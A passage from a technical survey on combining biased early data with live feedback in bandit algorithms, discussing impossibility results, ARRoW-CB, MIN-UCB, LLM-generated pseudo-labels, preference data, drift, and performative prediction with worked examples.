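Cheung and Lyu state the result for any large number of rounds T. With β between 0 and 1/2, option 2 is worse by T^(−β) in the matching world and better by more than that in the reversed world. ε, which is between 0 and β, measures how much a rule gains from the early data.

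| | Regret in the matching world | Regret in the reversed world |
|---|---|---|
| UCB from a cold start | order T^β log T | at most order T^β log T |
| Any rule that gains from early data | at most order T^(β−ε) log T | at least order T^(1−β) |

Because β is below 1/2, T^(1−β) is larger than √T and grows faster than the cold start's regret. If β is 1/4 and T is a million, T^β is about 32 and T^(1−β) is about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem covers every rule that bases its choices on past observations, including rules that choose partly at random.

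Similar limits hold beyond simple bandits. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied systems whose actions affect the situations they face next. They proved that, in the worst case, data from a slightly different environment do not reduce the order of the number of live samples needed to find a good policy. In *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data*, Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025) found a similar limit for a firm that sets prices using old sales records. Their method lets the firm choose a number α below 1/2. Over T rounds, its regret is about T^α if the old records are accurate enough, and otherwise at most about T^(1−α). Choosing a smaller α therefore reduces regret when the records are accurate but raises the possible regret when they are not.

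### What the impossibility result allows

Relying on early data may still help, although the theorem rules out a guarantee that it will. In the reading-time example, relying on the data saves at most about 445 minutes if they are right and adds at least about 7,000 minutes if they are wrong. A developer can therefore expect to save time on average only with reason to put the odds that the data are right above roughly 16 to 1. Many developers may have such reasons, but they can't get them from the early data alone.

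A warm start can help when the early data favor the right choices. *ParetoBandit* (2026) tested a system that sends each request to one of several language models. Compared with a cold start, a warm start reduced average regret by 9% to 37%, although the smallest reduction could have been due to chance. It also made results more consistent. Under tight budgets, the standard deviation of regret between runs was 4.6 with a warm start and 41.8 without one.

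### Identifying the best option

Some developers want to find the best option with few live tries rather than keep regret low along the way, as in a clinical trial that must choose a treatment with a limited chance of error. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, reach the same conclusion for this task. If δ is the permitted chance of error and the two options differ by δ^β, a cold start needs on the order of δ^(−2β) log(1/δ) live tries. They state that if a rule reduces this number by a factor of δ^ε when the early data are accurate, it must need more tries than a cold start in some other case, again by a power of δ.

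The size of that penalty is doubtful. One step of the proof requires a ratio to grow as δ shrinks, but it approaches 1 instead. Their two worlds also have different early data, so the comparison is less clean than Cheung and Lyu's.

In the reading-time example, suppose the developer wants to name the better story with at most a 5% chance of error, whichever world is real. The system must then name story 1 at least 95% of the time in the matching world and at most 5% of the time in the reversed one. This requires a divergence of at least 2.65 between the data from the two worlds. Each live visit to story 2 contributes 0.005, so the system needs at least 530 such visits on average, however many early labels the developer has.

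### Outside knowledge about the mismatch

The result doesn't apply if the developer knows enough about the mismatch to rule out the reversed world. The most direct way to rule it out is with an upper bound on how far each option's average could have moved. If neither story's average reading time could have changed by more than 0.02 minutes, story 1's is now at least 1.98 and story 2's is at most 1.97, so the early data are enough to show that story 1 is better. If the averages could have changed by 0.1 minutes, the reversed world is still possible and the system has to test story 2. Cheung and Lyu's own method, MIN-UCB, takes such a bound as an input. Zhang and colleagues' method, ARRoW-CB, needs no bound, but in a simple bandit like this one its guarantee is no better than a cold start's.

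The bound has to be set without the live results. To measure how far story 2 has moved, the system must show it to live readers, which uses up the visits that the early data were supposed to save. Cheung and Lyu conclude that a system can't beat a cold start by adjusting the bound as it runs. Yang and colleagues suggest setting it from older logs or expert knowledge of the field. A company could measure how far editors' scores differed from readers' behaviour in previous launches, though this assumes that the next launch will resemble them.

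A bound that is too low can bring back the original failure. In simulations with five options, Yang and colleagues found that their method still performed well when the bound was too low only for the worse options. When the bound was too low for all five, the method could do worse than one that ignored the early data. This fits the example of the two stories, where the harm came from undervaluing the better story.

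Knowing the minimum size of any change can also help. Qu and colleagues assume that each part of the environment has either stayed the same or changed by at least a known amount. A large change takes few visits to detect. If story 2's average had either stayed at 1.95 minutes or moved by at least half a minute, 100 live visits would almost always be enough to tell which, because the standard error of their average is only 0.1 minutes. The hardest changes to handle are those just large enough to reverse the ranking, since they take many visits to detect.

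When options share features, a developer may need to know which early lessons still hold, as well as the limit on the total mismatch. Suppose the page predicts reading time from a story's topic and length. If all of today's stories are equally long, an error in the effect of length shifts every prediction by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. An equally large error in the effect of topic could reverse the ranking. In *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) constructed three worlds with the same early data and the same limit on the total mismatch. In one world, a fixed choice has no regret, but every rule must incur regret in at least one of the other two.

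## Algorithms that decide how far to trust early labels

No rule can use early labels when they are right and safely ignore them when they are wrong, so every algorithm that combines early labels with live results involves a tradeoff. Zhang and colleagues' ARRoW-CB, from the same paper as their failure example, learns from live results how much weight to give the early labels, but its guarantee is weaker than UCB's. Cheung and Lyu's MIN-UCB keeps UCB's guarantee but requires the developer to specify in advance how far live averages could be from early ones.

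### How ARRoW-CB works

The name is short for Adaptive Reweighting for Robustly Warm-starting Contextual Bandits. The developer supplies the early labels, an exploration rate ε and a list of candidate weights λ between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 relies only on early labels, and a weight of 1 relies only on live feedback. For each visitor to the article page, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It reads the visitor's profile.
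2. It chooses a story. With probability ε, it picks one uniformly at random. Otherwise, it follows a policy drawn at random from those that the currently favoured weight has produced so far.
3. It records the visitor's loss on that story and turns it into an estimated loss for every story.
4. It trains one new policy for each weight. The policy for λ minimises λ × (total estimated live loss) + (1 − λ) × (total early loss).
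5. It favours the weight whose policies have had the lowest total estimated live loss.

The policies in step 4 train only on earlier visitors, so the current visitor is a fresh test of them in step 5.

Step 3 uses inverse propensity scoring. The algorithm divides the shown story's observed loss by the probability of choosing that story, and records zero for every other story. Suppose there are three stories, ε is 0.1 and the current policy favours the election report for a certain kind of visitor. The page shows these visitors the election report with probability 28/30, and the football story and the recipe with probability 1/30 each. Their true losses are 0.7 for the election report, 0.5 for football and 0.2 for the recipe. When the page shows the recipe, the algorithm records 0.2 / (1/30) = 6 for the recipe and 0 for the other two. One in 30 of these visitors sees the recipe, so its estimates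 average 6/30 = 0.2, which is the true loss.

The estimates are right on average but very noisy, and they get noisier as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.0125, each of the two neglected stories has a probability of 1/240, and the recipe's estimate is 48 once in 240 visitors and 0 the rest of the time. Without exploration, the algorithm would have no live estimate for the recipe.

The weight λ determines how quickly live feedback can outweigh the editors' labels. Suppose the editors labelled 100 profiles of this kind and gave the election report a loss of 0.1, football 0.5 and the recipe 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the policy switches from the election report to the recipe after about 140 live visitors. With λ = 0.032, it switches after about 4,200, and with λ = 0 it never switches.

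The algorithm compares the weights by their live results. Suppose ε is 0.1, the policy for λ = 1 has settled on the recipe, and the policy for λ = 0 still picks the election report. Over the next 100 visitors, the estimated loss for λ = 0 will exceed that for λ = 1 by 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. The algorithm will therefore almost certainly choose λ = 1 by then. With ε = 0.0125, the standard deviation is about 31, so the choice takes longer.

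### Measuring how useful the early labels are

Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing how much worse each policy is than the best live policy, first under early labels and then under live ones. Let L₀(π) and L₁(π) be the average loss of policy π under early and live labels, and let π* be the best live policy. The early labels are (α, Δ)-similar to the live ones if, for every policy π,

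L₀(π) − L₀(π*) ≥ α [L₁(π) − L₁(π*)] − Δ

If a policy does badly in live use, the early labels should show it doing badly too. The number α measures how much of the live difference appears in the early labels, and Δ measures how far those labels can mislead. If the early and live labels are identical, α = 1 and Δ = 0. In the example above, the election report is 0.5 worse than the recipe for live visitors but 0.7 better according to the editors, so α = 1 requires Δ to be at least 1.2.

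Replacing a share p of the labels with random ones lowers α to 1 − p and leaves Δ at 0. The early data become less informative but don't favour a wrong choice. If a share p of the labels is systematically wrong, α can stay at 1, but Δ may be as large as 2p.

The condition is one-sided, so early labels that exaggerate how bad the worse options are do no harm. It also covers experts who only mark the best story for each visitor instead of scoring every story. In that case α is 1, and Δ is twice the probability that some other story is at least as good as the one the best policy picks. The algorithm does not need the values of α and Δ, which appear only in the analysis.

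### What the regret bound guarantees

Let n be the number of early examples, T the number of live rounds, K the number of options, |Π| the number of policies under consideration and |Λ| the number of candidate weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average regret per round is at most

ε + 3√(ln(8T|Π|/δ) / T) + 32√(K ln(8T|Λ|/δ) / (εT)) + min over λ of (ln(eT)/T) Σₜ Gₜ(λ)

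The first term is the cost of random exploration, which continues for as long as the system runs. The second allows for chance differences between the visitors who happen to arrive and the wider population. The third is the cost of choosing a weight from noisy live estimates. The last is the loss from learning with the best weight on the list, where

Gₜ(λ) = [(1 − λ)nΔ + 2Vₜ(λ)] / [λt + (1 − λ)nα]

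The numerator adds the bias from misleading early labels, (1 − λ)nΔ, to a random error Vₜ(λ). The main part of that random error is

2√([λ²Kt/ε + (1 − λ)²n] ln(8T|Π|/δ))

The denominator is the amount of useful data. The bias disappears at λ = 1, where the formula describes a cold start, but at λ = 0 it stays at Δ/α no matter how many visitors arrive. Intermediate weights trade bias against random error.

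If the two sets of labels agree, a weight of λ = ε/(K + ε) balances the random error in the two sources. Each early example then counts as much as K/ε live ones, which is 30 when K is 3 and ε is 0.1. After t visitors, the system has the equivalent of n + εt/K early examples. (Zhang and colleagues invert this fraction in their text, but εt/K follows from their formula.) At those values of K and ε, a page with 1,000 early examples would need 30,000 visitors to double its information.

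The bound is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting performance. For three stories, 100,000 visitors, eight weights, ε = 0.0125 and δ = 0.05, the third term alone is 6.8, although average regret can't exceed 1. The page would need nearly 700 million visitors for that term to fall to 0.1.

### When expert labels are the truth

ARRoW-CB assumes that live feedback is the ground truth. In the machine translation case, where expert translations are the ground truth, it would eventually rely too heavily on user ratings. It sums losses over examples, so if λ, the weight on live feedback, is above 0, the growing number of user ratings eventually outweighs the fixed number of expert labels.

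Zhang and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm for this case, with two main changes. It averages the losses within each source before combining them, so each user rating has less influence as ratings accumulate. It also chooses λ by testing the policies on held-out expert labels instead of live feedback.

The algorithm works in stages that each end when the number of users has doubled. Every stage needs a fresh set of held-out expert labels, because earlier sets have already influenced which translations users see. A million users would require 20 stages, so the algorithm would divide 10,000 expert labels into 21 equal parts, leaving only 476 for training. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could avoid this splitting.

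User ratings can still help if they agree with the experts. With ten candidate translations and ε = 0.1, a million ratings are worth up to 10,000 additional expert labels. But the regret bound also contains a term for choosing λ that depends on the number of expert labels and doesn't shrink as more users arrive. The experiments cover only the case where live feedback is the standard, so they don't test this second algorithm.

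### Tests on 524 datasets

To test ARRoW-CB, Zhang and colleagues turned 524 public classification datasets into simulated bandit problems. The algorithm chose a class for each example, with a loss of 0 for the right class and 1 for any other. In the live phase, it received only the loss for the class it chose. Early examples made up 0.5% to 4% of each dataset and live examples 11.5% to 92%, so the ratio of live to early examples ranged from 2.875 to 184.

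The early labels came in ten conditions. One had no errors, and the other nine applied one of three kinds of error to 25%, 50% or 100% of the labels. The first kind replaced the label with a random class. The second replaced it with the next class on the list, which is always wrong. The third replaced it with the dataset's most common class, as a lazy annotator might.

The main baselines were a method that learned only from early labels and never updated, a method that learned only from live feedback, and a simple mixture. The mixture treated each early example as an ordinary bandit round and weighted both sources equally.

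| Early labels | Best method | Result for ARRoW-CB with eight weights |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Early labels only | Second |
| 25% replaced by the next class or the most common class | ARRoW-CB | First |
| All replaced by the next class | Live feedback only | Slightly behind the best |

The method that used only early labels performed best when they were correct, partly because it did not explore. When all the labels were wrong, ARRoW-CB fell slightly behind because it had to learn from live results to ignore the labels. Raising the exploration rate ε from 0.0125 to 0.1 narrowed the gap. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend less exploration when a developer expects good early labels and more when the labels could be badly wrong.

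The amount of live data mattered too. When a quarter of the labels had defaulted to the most common class, using only early labels worked well at a live-to-early data ratio of 2.875, while using only live feedback worked well at 184. ARRoW-CB beat both across the range. Over all ten conditions, it did better when it could choose among eight weights than when it could choose only 0 or 1, so partial trust was often better than relying on one source.

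ARRoW-CB was the only method at or near the top in every condition, so it is a sensible choice for a developer who knows nothing about the quality of the early labels. But the experiments were more favorable to it than live use would be, because Zhang and colleagues chose each method's learning rate after seeing which gave the lowest live cost, and a developer can't do that before launch. They also tested a simplified version that follows the latest policy instead of drawing from all past ones, so the regret bound doesn't strictly apply to it.

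The mismatch was also artificial. When a quarter of labels are wrong at random, the correct class is still the most common label for each kind of input, so a system with enough early labels could find the right answer from them alone. If editors instead completely misjudged one group of readers but understood everyone else, ARRoW-CB would have to give their labels too much weight for that group or too little for the rest, because it applies a single λ to all readers.

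Early and live examples came from the same mix of inputs in both the theory and the experiments. The results therefore don't cover a case where the early users are programmers and the live users want personal advice. Early labels could then be correct but of little use.

### MIN-UCB and a stated limit on the mismatch

MIN-UCB, the method of Cheung and Lyu, is for simple bandits without visitor profiles. The developer gives each option a number B, which must be at least as large as the difference between its early and live averages. With higher rewards better, the algorithm computes two optimistic estimates for each option. The first is the ordinary UCB score, which ignores the early data:

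U = x₁ + √(2c / n₁)

The second pools early and live data and adds an allowance for the mismatch:

U′ = (n₁x₁ + n₀x₀) / (n₁ + n₀) + √(2c / (n₁ + n₀)) + B · n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of early and live observations of the option, x₀ and x₁ are the averages of those observations, and c grows with the logarithm of the round number. If B is valid, the option's true live average is probably below both estimates. The algorithm therefore keeps the smaller estimate, which is more informative, and shows the option whose smaller estimate is highest.

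In the matching world from the reading-time example, story 1 averages 2.00 minutes and story 2 averages 1.95. Suppose each story has 10,000 early observations and, by round 1,000, the page has shown story 1 to 900 visitors and story 2 to 100. With Cheung and Lyu's settings, c is about 22.8.

| Limit on the mismatch, B | Story 1: U | Story 1: U′ | Story 2: U | Story 2: U′ | Next story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
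| 0.02 minutes | 2.23 | 2.08 | 2.63 | 2.04 | Story 1 |
| 1 minute | 2.23 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.01 | Story 2 |

With a limit of 0.02 minutes, the early data make story 2 look unpromising, and the page continues with story 1. A limit of one minute is valid but useless, because it allows for so much mismatch that the algorithm ignores the early data and makes the same choice as it would from a cold start.

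Cheung and Lyu also calculate how much live testing the early data can replace. If an option is worse than the best one by d, its n₀ early observations do the work of

n₀ · (1 − ω/d)² live ones, where ω = B + (early average − live average)

and of none if ω is d or more. In the example d is 0.05 and the averages have not changed, so ω = B = 0.02. The 10,000 early observations of story 2 are then worth 10,000 × 0.6² = 3,600 live ones. If B is 0.05 or more, they are worth nothing. Cheung and Lyu prove a lower bound on regret with nearly the same saving in it, so a better algorithm could not get much more out of the same information.

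The direction of the error matters as well as its size, because early data that understate a bad option's average help the system drop it. Suppose B is 0.02 and story 2's live average is 1.95. If its early average was 1.93, ω is 0 and all 10,000 early observations count. If its early average was 1.97, ω is 0.04 and they count as only 400.

In simulations with four options, 10,000 rounds and 10,000 early observations of each option, MIN-UCB beat a cold start when B was small and matched it when B was large. More early data helped only when B was small. Every limit in these tests was valid, so the results don't show how MIN-UCB performs when the developer is wrong about the mismatch.

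### Why ARRoW-CB does not contradict the impossibility result

Zhang and colleagues prove that ARRoW-CB does at most slightly worse than learning from live feedback alone, and that it can do better when the early labels are good. This is compatible with Cheung and Lyu's proof that a similar-sounding combination is impossible, because the two proofs use different cold-start baselines.

Cheung and Lyu compare their algorithm with UCB, which explores a poor option less and less. Zhang and colleagues compare ARRoW-CB with a cold start that also makes random choices at a fixed rate ε. Setting ε to about T^(−1/3) best balances the loss from exploring against the noise in the estimates, and gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3). (Zhang and colleagues print the exponent for ε as −2/3, which would give a weaker guarantee.) Cheung and Lyu point out that for simple bandits the T^(2/3) bound is no better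 than that of explore-then-commit, a basic method that tests each option a fixed number of times and then sticks with the one that looks best.

Over the 541 million rounds of the earlier failure example, UCB's regret was 400 from a cold start and 54 million from a warm start. With ε = T^(−1/3), or about 1 in 815, ARRoW-CB's random choices alone would add about 33,000 to its regret. It would avoid UCB's warm-start failure, but its regret would be at least 80 times that of UCB from a cold start.

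ARRoW-CB's guarantee is also consistent with the impossibility result. If the two options differ by T^(−β), random exploration adds about T^(2/3−β) to ARRoW-CB's regret, while UCB's regret from a cold start is about T^β. With good early labels, ARRoW-CB can therefore beat UCB only if β is above 1/3. In that case, the impossibility result implies that ARRoW-CB's regret is at least of order T^(1−β) when the labels are misleading, which is less than the T^(2/3) its guarantee allows.

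ARRoW-CB helps more when the best story depends on the visitor. With three stories and 100 kinds of visitor, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible policies, and learning among them from noisy live estimates alone is slow. In the regret bound, the number of policies contributes ln 3¹⁰⁰, or about 110, while choosing among eight weights contributes only ln 8, or about 2. Good early labels can therefore largely determine the policy, with live feedback used mainly to choose the weight.

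### Setting the strength of a warm start by hand

A developer can also decide in advance how many live observations the early data are worth. *ParetoBandit*, the system that sends each request to one of several language models, estimates each model's quality from early data, then weights that estimate as if it came from a chosen number of observations. It also discounts old data over time, so the influence of a poor initial estimate fades.

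The experiments varied the strength and quality of the early data. They used 1,824 test requests and three language models, and another language model scored the answers. In the worst case, the early data swapped the scores of the best and worst models. The median regret from a cold start was 78.2.

| Strength (observations) | Median regret with representative early data | Median regret with swapped scores |
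|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| 100 | 61.9 | 89.9 |
| 1,000 | 55.5 | 106.9 |

At a strength of 1,000, the early data reduced regret by 22.7 when they were right and increased it by 28.7 when they were reversed. A strength of 10 kept more than half the benefit with no apparent harm. The size of the early sample mattered little, as 1,680 representative prompts did as well as 8,373.

However, the comparison overstates the benefit of the warm start, because the cold-start system also had a higher exploration rate. One set of early data contained only mathematics questions, on which all three models did well, so it gave almost no information about which model was better. Even so, median regret was between 60.9 and 66.7, depending on the strength. Some of that improvement probably came from exploring less. The simulated mistake was also fairly easy to correct, because the third model, whose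 scores were not swapped, was nearly as good as the best one. The simulation also had only 1,824 requests, which limited the harm a bad start could cause.

### Predictions from language models

A developer with no early labels might use a language model to generate them. Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, tested this on news recommendation. For each visitor, GPT-4o-mini read the titles of articles the person had clicked and predicted whether they would click each of five candidates. The system chose one article and observed the result. It then added the predictions for the other four to its data, weighting each as a fraction of a real observation.

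One version adjusts this fraction according to the language model's accuracy. It compares the prediction for the displayed article with what the visitor did, keeps a running average E of the squared error, and gives each prediction the weight

w = w₀ e^(−ηE)

where w₀ is the maximum weight and η controls how sharply errors reduce it. This is similar in spirit to ARRoW-CB, which also uses live results to decide how much to trust another source.

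| Source of predictions | Weight | Regret after 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 32 |
| Question about whether the reader will click | Fixed at 0.1 | 26 |
| Generic question about the reward of each option | Fixed at 0.1 | 35 |
| Question about whether the reader will click | Adjusted, with w₀ = 0.3 and η = 10 | 33 |

The best version reduced regret by 19%, but that amounts to six extra clicks in a single run of 100 visitors, which could easily be chance. On a second task, deciding which mushrooms to eat from coded descriptions, the predictions raised regret from 265 to 295, and to 365 with a longer prompt.

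Pershin and colleagues argue that the adjusted version failed because it reduced the weight too much, to below 0.02. But they also report that E settled between 0.05 and 0.08. By their formula, this gives weights of 0.13 to 0.18, which are higher than the fixed weight of 0.1 that worked best, so the cause of the failure is unclear.

A small error is also poor evidence that the predictions are useful. Only about 38% of visitors would have clicked at least one of the five articles, so a regret of 33 means the system got roughly five clicks. Predicting a 5% chance of a click for every article would have given a squared error of about 0.05 without distinguishing between articles. A better test would compare the language model's error with that of such a constant prediction.

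Adding predictions as data can also bring back the failure that ARRoW-CB was meant to prevent. If the system has shown an article to 5 of 100 visitors, the predictions for the other 95, each with a weight of 0.1, count as 9.5 observations. They make up about two thirds of the article's estimate and shrink its uncertainty bonus, so if the language model's predictions are too low, they can keep the system from testing the article. Some of the schedules that Pershin and colleagues describe would limit this effect by lowering the weight over time.

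### Raters of varying competence

Early data for chatbots often consist of people's comparisons between two answers, and those people may have been careless or mistaken. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) models these two faults separately. Its method, warmPref-PS, starts from comparisons and then learns from live numerical ratings.

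A parameter β measures how carefully a rater chooses. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model, so a rater with β = 0 chooses at random and one with a large β almost always picks the answer they think is better. A second parameter, s, describes the rater's knowledge. It is the standard deviation of the random error in how much the rater thinks each feature of an answer is worth. Unlike the noise from careless choices, this error stays the same across all of the rater's comparisons.

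The second parameter keeps the system from becoming overconfident. Suppose answers differ in only one feature and individual live ratings vary with a standard deviation of 1. Even unlimited comparisons would show only what the rater believes that feature is worth, leaving its true value uncertain with standard deviation s. An average of 1/s² live ratings is equally precise, so if s is 0.1, any number of comparisons is worth at most 100 live ratings. In the failure example, UCB treated 4,000 early labels as 4,000 live ones.

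warmPref-PS builds its prior from the comparisons, then chooses answers by Thompson sampling and updates that prior with each live rating. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the same model could adapt a chatbot to one person, with s measuring how much that person's tastes differ from the general population's.

Choosing s is difficult because comparisons alone can reveal a careless rater, who answers similar questions inconsistently, but can't distinguish a rater who is consistently mistaken from one who is consistently right. The developer has to set s from outside knowledge, as with the limit B in MIN-UCB, or estimate it from live ratings. In simulations, warmPref-PS performed worse when it had the wrong competence values or had to estimate them, but it still outperformed the algorithms it was compared with.

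Agnihotri and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough to identify the best answer, and find that more careful raters need fewer. That result assumes raters know the true value of every feature, so it covers carelessness but not reward shift. They also average regret over the situations that are plausible under the model, so good average performance can hide heavy losses in a few of them. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) extends the approach to tasks that take several steps, where raters compare whole sequences of actions.

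## Change after launch, from outside and from the system itself

Users keep changing after a system starts learning from them, although most of the algorithms in the previous section assume that they stay the same. Some of this change would happen without the system, as when an election ends or a new group of users arrives. The system causes the rest, because its outputs affect what people do and which examples it learns from next.

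### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift can be sudden, as when interest in election reports collapses the day after the vote, or gradual, as when readers come to prefer shorter articles over the course of a year. It is recurring when an earlier state returns. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates recurring drift with records of the places New Yorkers visit. On weekday mornings people go to offices and coffee shops, on weekend mornings to gyms and churches, and in the evenings to bars.

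The type of drift determines what a developer should do with old data. After a sudden change, the developer should usually discard earlier data because they can mislead. Under gradual drift, old data slowly become less useful. Under recurring drift, old data can become useful again. For example, last Saturday's data may help predict next Saturday even if they predict Monday poorly.

### How much past data to keep

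Suppose a company asks one randomly chosen user a day whether an answer was good, and estimates today's approval rate by averaging the last w replies. If single replies have standard deviation σ, the average has a random error with variance σ²/w. A longer window reduces this error, but it also brings in older replies. If approval moves steadily by δ a day, the replies in the window are about w/2 days old on average, so the estimate lags behind the truth by about δw/2. Squaring the lag and adding the variance gives the expected squared error:

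σ²/w + δ²w²/4

The error is smallest where its slope, −σ²/w² + δ²w/2, is zero. This happens when

w³ = 2σ²/δ²

For yes-or-no replies with approval near 50%, σ is about 0.5. If approval moves by 0.1 percentage points a day, δ is 0.001, so w³ is 500,000 and the best window is about 79 days. The typical error is then 6.9 percentage points, compared with 11.2 for a 20-day window and 10.6 for a 200-day one.

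A company that collects more data should look back over a shorter period. With 100 replies a day, the daily average has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best window shrinks to 17 days and the typical error falls to 1.5 points. If drift is an eighth as fast, the best window is four times as long.

By the same reasoning, early labels become less useful with age. Even an unlimited number of labels that are a days old gives an estimate that is off by δa, and σ²/(δa)² fresh replies would give an equally good one. At the drift rate above, labels are worth at most 278 fresh replies after 30 days, 25 after 100 days, and about two after a year. Steady drift in one direction is the worst case. If approval instead moves up or down by 0.1 points at random each day, the changes partly cancel, and 100-day-old labels are worth up to 2,500 fresh replies.

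The age of the early data also matters for MIN-UCB, which needs a limit B on the mismatch between early and live averages. In the reading-time example, the early data were useful when B was 0.02 minutes but worthless when it was 0.05. If reading times can drift by 0.001 minutes a day, delaying the launch by 30 days raises B from 0.02 to 0.05.

### Regret against a moving best policy

Regret, as defined so far, compares a system with the best single policy in hindsight, but under drift even that policy can be poor. Suppose an app recommends either a coffee shop or a gym to 100 people each morning. On weekdays 30% of them accept the coffee shop and 10% the gym, and at weekends the figures are reversed. Always recommending the coffee shop is the best fixed policy and gets 170 acceptances a week, so it has no regret by the usual definition. Switching to the gym at weekends would get 210. Dynamic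 regret compares the system with the best choice at each moment, so for a system that always recommends the coffee shop it grows by 40 acceptances a week for as long as the system runs.

Shen and colleagues give a bound on dynamic regret for a system that starts learning afresh every H rounds. Let T be the total number of rounds, d the number of features and P the total distance that preferences move over all T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, dynamic regret is at most

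H · P + d · T/√H

Restarting less often raises the first term because the system relies on stale data, while restarting more often raises the second because the system keeps relearning from little data. The best H is (dT/P)^(2/3), which gives regret of order d^(2/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3). If preferences move by δ every round, P is δT and the best H is (d/δ)^(2/3), which scales with δ in the same way as the best averaging window. Regret then grows in proportion to T. Earlier theory gives a lower bound of the same order, so no restart rule can make average regret vanish while preferences keep moving at a constant speed.

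### Evidence that models age

Two studies from 2022 measured how performance changes over time in models that predate today's chatbots. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues collected five datasets with timestamps, including news articles and patient records, and tested 13 training methods on them. Performance fell by an average of 20% between data from the training period and later data, and methods designed to cope with shift did not solve the problem. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. They observed degradation over time in 91% of cases.

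Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of prompts shows that requests to chatbots drift, as do the changing habits of ChatGPT users. Neither shows by itself that answers get worse, since a model may handle the new requests just as well.

Recommendation offers a more direct test of how to handle drift. Shen and colleagues compared several bandit algorithms on short videos and on ten months of visits to places in New York and Tokyo. Each algorithm chose one of 25 categories at a time. Their own method, HyperBandit+, divides the week into 35 periods and uses a neural network to adjust its estimate of users' preferences to the current period. It also has a warm start from interactions generated by a language model. The table gives each algorithm's total reward as a multiple of the reward from random choices.

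| Algorithm | Videos | New York | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB, which assumes that preferences never change | 3.02 | 4.70 | 10.44 |
| DLinUCB, which detects changes and drops outdated models | 2.22 | 4.07 | 7.96 |
| ADTS, which discards what it learned before the last change | 1.46 | 2.90 | 6.49 |
| HyperBandit+ | 5.08 | 8.49 | 14.00 |

Both algorithms built to detect change did worse than LinUCB, which ignores it. They treat each swing between weekday and weekend as a permanent change, so they discard information that would be useful again a few days later. The video data are more regular than real life because they consist of one week sampled 16 times. But the algorithms rank the same on the New York and Tokyo data, which are a real sequence of visits.

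The evidence that HyperBandit+ wins by tracking time is weaker. With its time-aware network frozen at its starting values, it still earned 13.73 in Tokyo, so most of its lead over LinUCB there came from something else. In New York, freezing the network reduced the reward from 8.49 to 6.57, but dividing the week into seven periods instead of 35 hardly changed the reward. The proof also has no term for the error that the warm start's generated interactions would add if the language model misjudged users. It counts those interactions only as evidence that reduces uncertainty.

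### When predictions change what they predict

A system can also cause the drift it has to adapt to. Suppose the article page shows two stories, one above the other. In the lower slot, 10% of visitors would click story A and 12% would click story B. The top slot doubles a story's clicks. The editors prefer A, so the page launches with A on top, and 20% of visitors click A while 12% click B. A developer who retrains on these clicks without recording position will conclude that A is more popular and leave it on top.

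If the page had launched with B on top, B would have had 24% and A 10%, and retraining would have kept B there. Both arrangements are stable, but the page gets 34 clicks per 100 visitors with B on top and 32 with A on top. The editors' early labels determined which arrangement lasted. The page collects live feedback on both stories, unlike the two-option bandit, but it still keeps the arrangement that gets fewer clicks.

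Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general framework for such cases. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Let D(θ) be the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be that model's loss on a case Z. The performative risk is the loss the model incurs on the data it brings about:

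PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

Retraining doesn't minimise this quantity directly. It holds the data from the current model θₜ fixed and finds the next model:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

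Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a lender. Suppose half of applicants are high-risk and half low-risk. At a single interest rate, 70% of the high-risk group and 30% of the low-risk group default. The lender then starts setting interest rates by predicted risk of default. The default rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the prediction is above 50%, because the borrower is charged a higher interest rate, and falls by 0.2 points for each point below 50%.

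The lender's first model, trained on data from before the launch, predicts a 70% default rate for the high-risk group. The higher interest rate pushes actual defaults up to 74%. A model retrained on those defaults predicts 74%, which raises defaults to 74.8%. With further retraining, the rate settles at 75%, where the forecast matches actual defaults and retraining no longer changes it.

Yet the stable model, with a mean squared error of 0.1875, is not optimal. The optimal model forecasts default rates of 83.3% for the high-risk group and 16.7% for the low-risk group, and its error is 0.1833. Both forecasts are wrong, but using them moves the actual default rates to 76.7% and 23.3%, and these more extreme outcomes are easier to predict. "Optimal" here means only that the lender's measure of loss is as low as possible. High-risk borrowers are worse off under the optimal model than under the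 stable one, and worse off under either than when everyone paid the same interest rate.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always achievable, no matter how predictions influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. For example, the lender's 75% forecast is accurate partly because it harms the people it describes.

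The 2020 definitions also can't express the effect of the first deployment, because they compare deployed models only with one another, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out. In the lending example, that effect is the rise in defaults among high-risk applicants from 70% to 74%.

### When retraining settles down

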